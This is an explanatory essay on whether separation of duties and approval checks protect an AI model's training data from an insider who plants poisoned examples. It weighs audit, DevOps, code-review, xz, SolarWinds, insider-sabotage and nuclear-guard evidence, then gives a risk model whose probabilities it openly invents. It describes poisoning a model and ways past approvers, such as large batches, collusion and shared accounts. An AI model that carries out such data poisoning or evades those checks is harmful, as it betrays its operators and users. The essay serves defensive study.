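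In the 2015 working paper, Donelson and colleagues used 14,093 annual audit opinions, of which 1,488 reported a material weakness. They found 127 frauds through settled lawsuits and US government enforcement cases. They paired 1,406 of the opinions that reported a weakness with opinions that reported none, on companies similar in size, losses, sales growth, mergers and other features. Within three years, a fraud came to light after 2.49% of the opinions with a weakness and 0.92% of the others.

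The weak controls may not have caused this difference. Managers who tolerate weak controls may just be more prone to fraud, but then a weakness should also predict frauds that begin in later years, and it predicted only those already under way. The auditor's report may also prompt somebody to investigate, but the result held when Donelson and colleagues left out every fraud whose lawsuit or charges mentioned the report. Matching can't remove differences that nobody measured, though this is still much stronger evidence than a collection of known frauds.

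Company-wide weaknesses, such as poorly trained accounting staff or a weak internal audit team, predicted fraud, but weaknesses confined to one process or account didn't predict it on their own. In 27 cases the fraud was already under way when the auditor reported a weakness, and only five of those frauds were in the area where the auditor had found the problem.

More than 90% of the frauds implicated the chief executive or the chief financial officer, who can usually get round a control on a single process, such as dataset approval. An engineer at the support company can't, so the finding is only weak evidence against using dataset approval to stop engineers. It is more relevant to an executive who orders the approver to sign, and it suggests that the company needs competent auditors whom the executive doesn't control.

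A clean audit is weak reassurance, however. According to the American Accounting Association's *Much criticized though it has been, this financial rule provides early warning* (2017), auditors had reported a control weakness before only 36 of the 127 frauds. In the other 91 cases, either the auditors missed a weakness or executives got around controls that worked.

### Does outside approval make software changes safer?

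The main evidence against adding approvers comes from DORA, a research programme that surveys people who build and run software. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* cites its 2019 finding that teams delivered software more slowly when they needed approval from a senior manager or a change advisory board (a committee that decides which changes may go live). DORA found no evidence that a smaller share of these teams' changes caused problems in the live service. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* states that organisations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers.

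DORA's explanation is that slow approval encourages teams to save up changes and release them in large batches, which carry more risk. People far removed from a change may also not understand what it will do. Both problems could affect training data. If approval takes three weeks, the engineer will submit 600 conversations at once instead of 30 at a time, and 60 poisoned ones are easier to hide in the larger batch. A compliance manager who has never worked in customer support would struggle to judge whether a new returns policy needs 60 examples.

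Cause and effect could also run the other way, because organisations often respond to failures by adding approvals, as DORA points out. DORA also counts speed as part of performance, so any step that takes time will count against a team. By contrast, the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found in *Implementing Technology Change* that firms with longer-established governance had a higher share of successful changes. This is only a correlation too, and governance covers much more than approval boards. The FCA also linked heavy reliance on old technology to failed changes, so the firms' computer systems may explain some of the difference.

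Neither organisation counted sabotage. The refund engineer's model would run smoothly and answer customers well, so its release would count as a success under DORA's method. The finding that outside approval doesn't reduce failures is therefore weak evidence about whether such approval would stop her.

DORA still recommends that a second person review each change. A colleague does this during development, and the development platform records the approval, which DORA considers enough to satisfy rules on segregation of duties. *Accelerate* adds that the reviewer must have had no part in writing the change but can belong to the same team. At the support company this would be dynamic separation, with approvers who understand the data but are also more likely to be the engineer's friends.

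DORA also recommends automatic checks that flag high-risk changes for closer attention. The support company could have a program send every batch that mentions refunds to a stricter review, so the engineer couldn't avoid that review by calling her change trivial.

### What code reviewers miss

Studies of code review show that the reviewer's knowledge matters. In 2014, Andrew Meneely and colleagues analysed 159,254 code reviews from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, and 667 security flaws that the reviewers had missed. Files with more reviewers were more likely to contain a flaw, even after the researchers allowed for file size. Developers may ask more people to look at difficult code, so the extra reviewers didn't necessarily do any harm. Files were less likely to contain a flaw if their reviewers had worked on fixing security flaws before.

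In a smaller study, Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers in 2013 to review a web application with known security flaws. None found every flaw, and the more experienced developers weren't reliably better. This suggests that the support company should train approvers on examples of poisoned data rather than assume that a senior engineer will recognise it.

Those flaws were accidental. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested deliberate ones by sending a handful of faulty changes to the maintainers of Linux under false names. They claimed to have shown that an attacker could get such changes accepted. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board later examined the messages and concluded that the maintainers had rejected or ignored every faulty change. The researchers withdrew their paper after developers objected to being studied without their consent. Even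 if both sides had agreed about what happened, so few attempts couldn't have given a useful detection rate.

### xz and SolarWinds

Two attacks show where a second check is needed. One targeted xz Utils, a set of compression tools that comes with most versions of Linux. Somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed to it for more than two years and gained the right both to change the code and to publish new versions. In early 2024, Jia Tan published two versions with a backdoor that could have let an attacker run commands on many Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor that March after noticing that logins on his test system took about half a second longer than they should. By then, it had reached mostly test versions of Linux.

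The attacker had hidden the malicious program in files that looked like test samples. The script that activated it was in the published release but not in the public source code, so volunteers who read that code couldn't have seen the script. A separate releaser who built the package from the public code would have left the script out. This supports having different people write the material and prepare the release.

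A separate releaser might not have stopped the attack, though. The project's main maintainer had little time, and several accounts, probably fake, had pressed him to accept more help. An attacker who spends two years earning trust might become the releaser too. The sample files would probably have passed an ordinary review, because people can't read compressed data and test samples are a normal part of such a project. Someone approving training data has the same problem with poisoned examples that look clean.

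In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in December 2020, intruders altered the software while it was being built from source code for release. The intruders, whom the US government linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, broke into the build system for SolarWinds' network-management product, Orion. Their program waited for a build to start, replaced one source file with a malicious version, and restored the original afterwards. Developers who looked at the stored code found nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the finished product, and up to 18,000 customers installed it, although the intruders then attacked far fewer of them.

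Even a perfect separation between the people who wrote SolarWinds' code and the people who reviewed it would not have stopped the attack, because the attackers inserted their code through the build system. The support company's equivalent of the build system is its training system. A software company can rebuild its product on an isolated machine and look for differences. This works less well for models because training runs usually differ slightly even when nobody has tampered with them.

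Neither attack shows how often this happens. In thousands of small projects, one person both writes and releases the code, and nobody reports on the ones where nothing goes wrong.

### Insiders who sabotage systems

In 2005, CERT, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and the US Secret Service published a study of 49 people who had sabotaged their employers' computer systems between 1996 and 2002. Most had received administrator or similar rights when they were hired, but fewer than half still had authorised access at the time of the attack. Most acted after a bad experience at work, such as a dismissal, and had planned the attack.

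Most also used somebody else's account, a shared account or one they had secretly created. Such accounts can defeat two-person approval because the system counts accounts rather than people. If the refund engineer knows the password of an old test account with approval rights, she can be both curator and approver. The company therefore has to find and close these accounts. The engineer in Beijing used a similar old login to delete a games department's files.

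CERT and the Secret Service studied only attackers, so their data can't show whether employers that divided duties suffered less sabotage. Most victims noticed the attack only when a system behaved strangely or stopped working, so the sample probably contains few attackers who planted something as hard to notice as a backdoor.

### Can more guards make a site less safe?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts called for more guards at US nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that this could backfire in three ways. Each new guard might be a traitor, and one traitor can defeat the whole force, which Sagan called a common-mode error. Guards may also become less careful because they rely on each other ("social shirking"), and people may take more risks because they feel safer ("overcompensation").

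All three could happen at the support company if it appointed a second approver. An attacker would have another person to bribe, each approver might skim the batch because the other was reading it, and the head of engineering might let more people edit the data.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied to Sagan by testing his numbers on shirking. Sagan had assumed that a single guard was 75% effective and that each additional guard reduced everybody's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If each of n guards has a chance e of stopping an attack, and their chances are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one of them stops it is

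1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

Bunn thought it more plausible that each new guard would reduce the others' remaining effectiveness by a fixed proportion. He tried 15% and 5%, for which the formula gives the following results.

| Guards | Each new guard subtracts 15 points | Each new guard takes away 15% of what is left | Each new guard takes away 5% of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
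| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | over 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, a third guard makes the site slightly less safe and a sixth makes the whole force useless, while under either of Bunn's assumptions, six guards are much better than one. Bunn points out that there were no public data on how strong these effects are, so nobody knows which column is closest to the truth. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a security force and found support for two of Sagan's three ideas, including common-mode error, though a simulation can only show what would happen if its assumptions about guards were correct.

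Most companies will choose between one approver and two, and even by Sagan's numbers two are better. For the second approver to add nothing, each approver's chance of catching poison would have to fall from 75% to 50%. That could happen if each assumed the other was doing the reading. The company can make this less likely by having them record their decisions separately, or by giving them different tasks, with one reading the conversations and the other checking them against the vendor's delivery.

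The danger from a traitor depends on the approval rule. Suppose each of two approvers has an independent 5% chance of colluding with the engineer. If either signature is enough, her chance of finding a willing approver is almost 10%, up from 5% with a single approver. If she needs both signatures, her chance of getting them falls to 0.25%. Bunn similarly argues that a larger guard force has enough people to keep at least two present wherever one insider could cause a catastrophe. People who handle nuclear weapons routinely follow a two-person rule, and Russia's nuclear weapons guards follow a three-person rule.

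Bunn also worried about adding guards in a hurry. Interviews at some US nuclear plants suggested that the rush after 2001 had weakened background checks and left guards overtired. A company that turns ten busy engineers into approvers in a week can expect them to be overtired too.

### From accidents to attacks

Much of the software evidence concerns accidents, so it is a poor guide to how well a reviewer will catch deliberate attacks. A reviewer who catches 80% of honest labelling mistakes will probably catch a smaller share of poisoned examples, because an engineer who plants them can choose the ones he is least likely to notice, learn from each rejection and try again. Bunn notes that security designers face intelligent opponents who may think of something the designers didn't, whereas safety engineers mostly deal with natural hazards and human error.

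But a second check can also deter attackers, though it can't deter accidents. The engineer might abandon her plan if she expects a colleague to phone the vendor, whereas people mislabel conversations whether or not anyone will read them afterwards. None of the studies here measured deterrence, which would be hard to measure because nobody records the frauds that people decided against. A company therefore can't get a failure rate for poisoning by adjusting the rate for ordinary software changes by a fixed amount.

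### A model with invented numbers

The simple calculation below shows how the two main benefits of separation differ. Its inputs are all invented probabilities, because nobody has measured the real ones for training data.

Suppose that n people can write to the approved data and that each has a probability p of tampering with it in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

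1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 50 writers and a 0.1% yearly chance for each, the total risk is about 4.9% a year. Cutting the number of writers to five reduces it to about 0.5%.

Now suppose the company also requires an approver's signature on every change. The approver colludes with probability c and otherwise misses a fraction m of the tampering. The share of tampering that gets past him is

c + (1 − c)m

If the approver colludes 5% of the time and otherwise misses half of the poisoning attempts, 52.5% of attempts get through. With 50 writers, the annual risk is then about 4.9% × 52.5%, or 2.6%, ignoring the rare years with more than one attempt. If he still colludes 5% of the time but otherwise misses only 5% of attempts, the risk is about 0.48%. If he can't recognise the poison at all, his miss rate, m, is 1 and his approval makes no difference.

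| | No approver | Approver misses half | Approver misses 5% | Approver can't recognise the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 writers | 4.9% | 2.6% | 0.48% | 4.9% |
| 5 writers | 0.5% | 0.26% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

With 50 writers, adding a very good approver happens to reduce the risk about as much as removing 45 of them. Removing writers prevents them from adding even poison that nobody can recognise, but it does nothing about the five who remain. The approver checks everyone's changes and may also catch honest mistakes, but he helps only with poison that he can recognise or trace to a suspicious source. Even if he recognised all of it, collusion would leave a risk of about 0.24% with 50 writers.

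The model also assumes that people's failures are unrelated. The CERT cases suggest they can be related, because one event, such as a round of layoffs, can anger many employees at once. Suppose layoffs happen in one year out of ten. In those years each writer has a 1% chance of tampering and the approver has a 50% chance of colluding, while in other years nobody does either. The average yearly chances are still 0.1% for tampering and 5% for colluding. But with 50 writers and an approver who misses 5% of tampering when not colluding, the yearly risk is about 2.1% instead of 0.48%, because the approver is most likely to collude in the same years that writers are most likely to tamper. With five writers it is about 0.26% instead of 0.05%.

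A shared computer system can undermine both protections at once. Suppose an intruder has a 0.5% chance each year of taking over the company's login system and being able to act as any employee. The intruder could then write the poison from one account and approve it from another, however few writers there are. For a company with five writers and the better approver, the total risk rises from 0.05% to about 0.55%. That company would reduce its risk far more by securing its login system than by removing another writer or finding a more careful approver.
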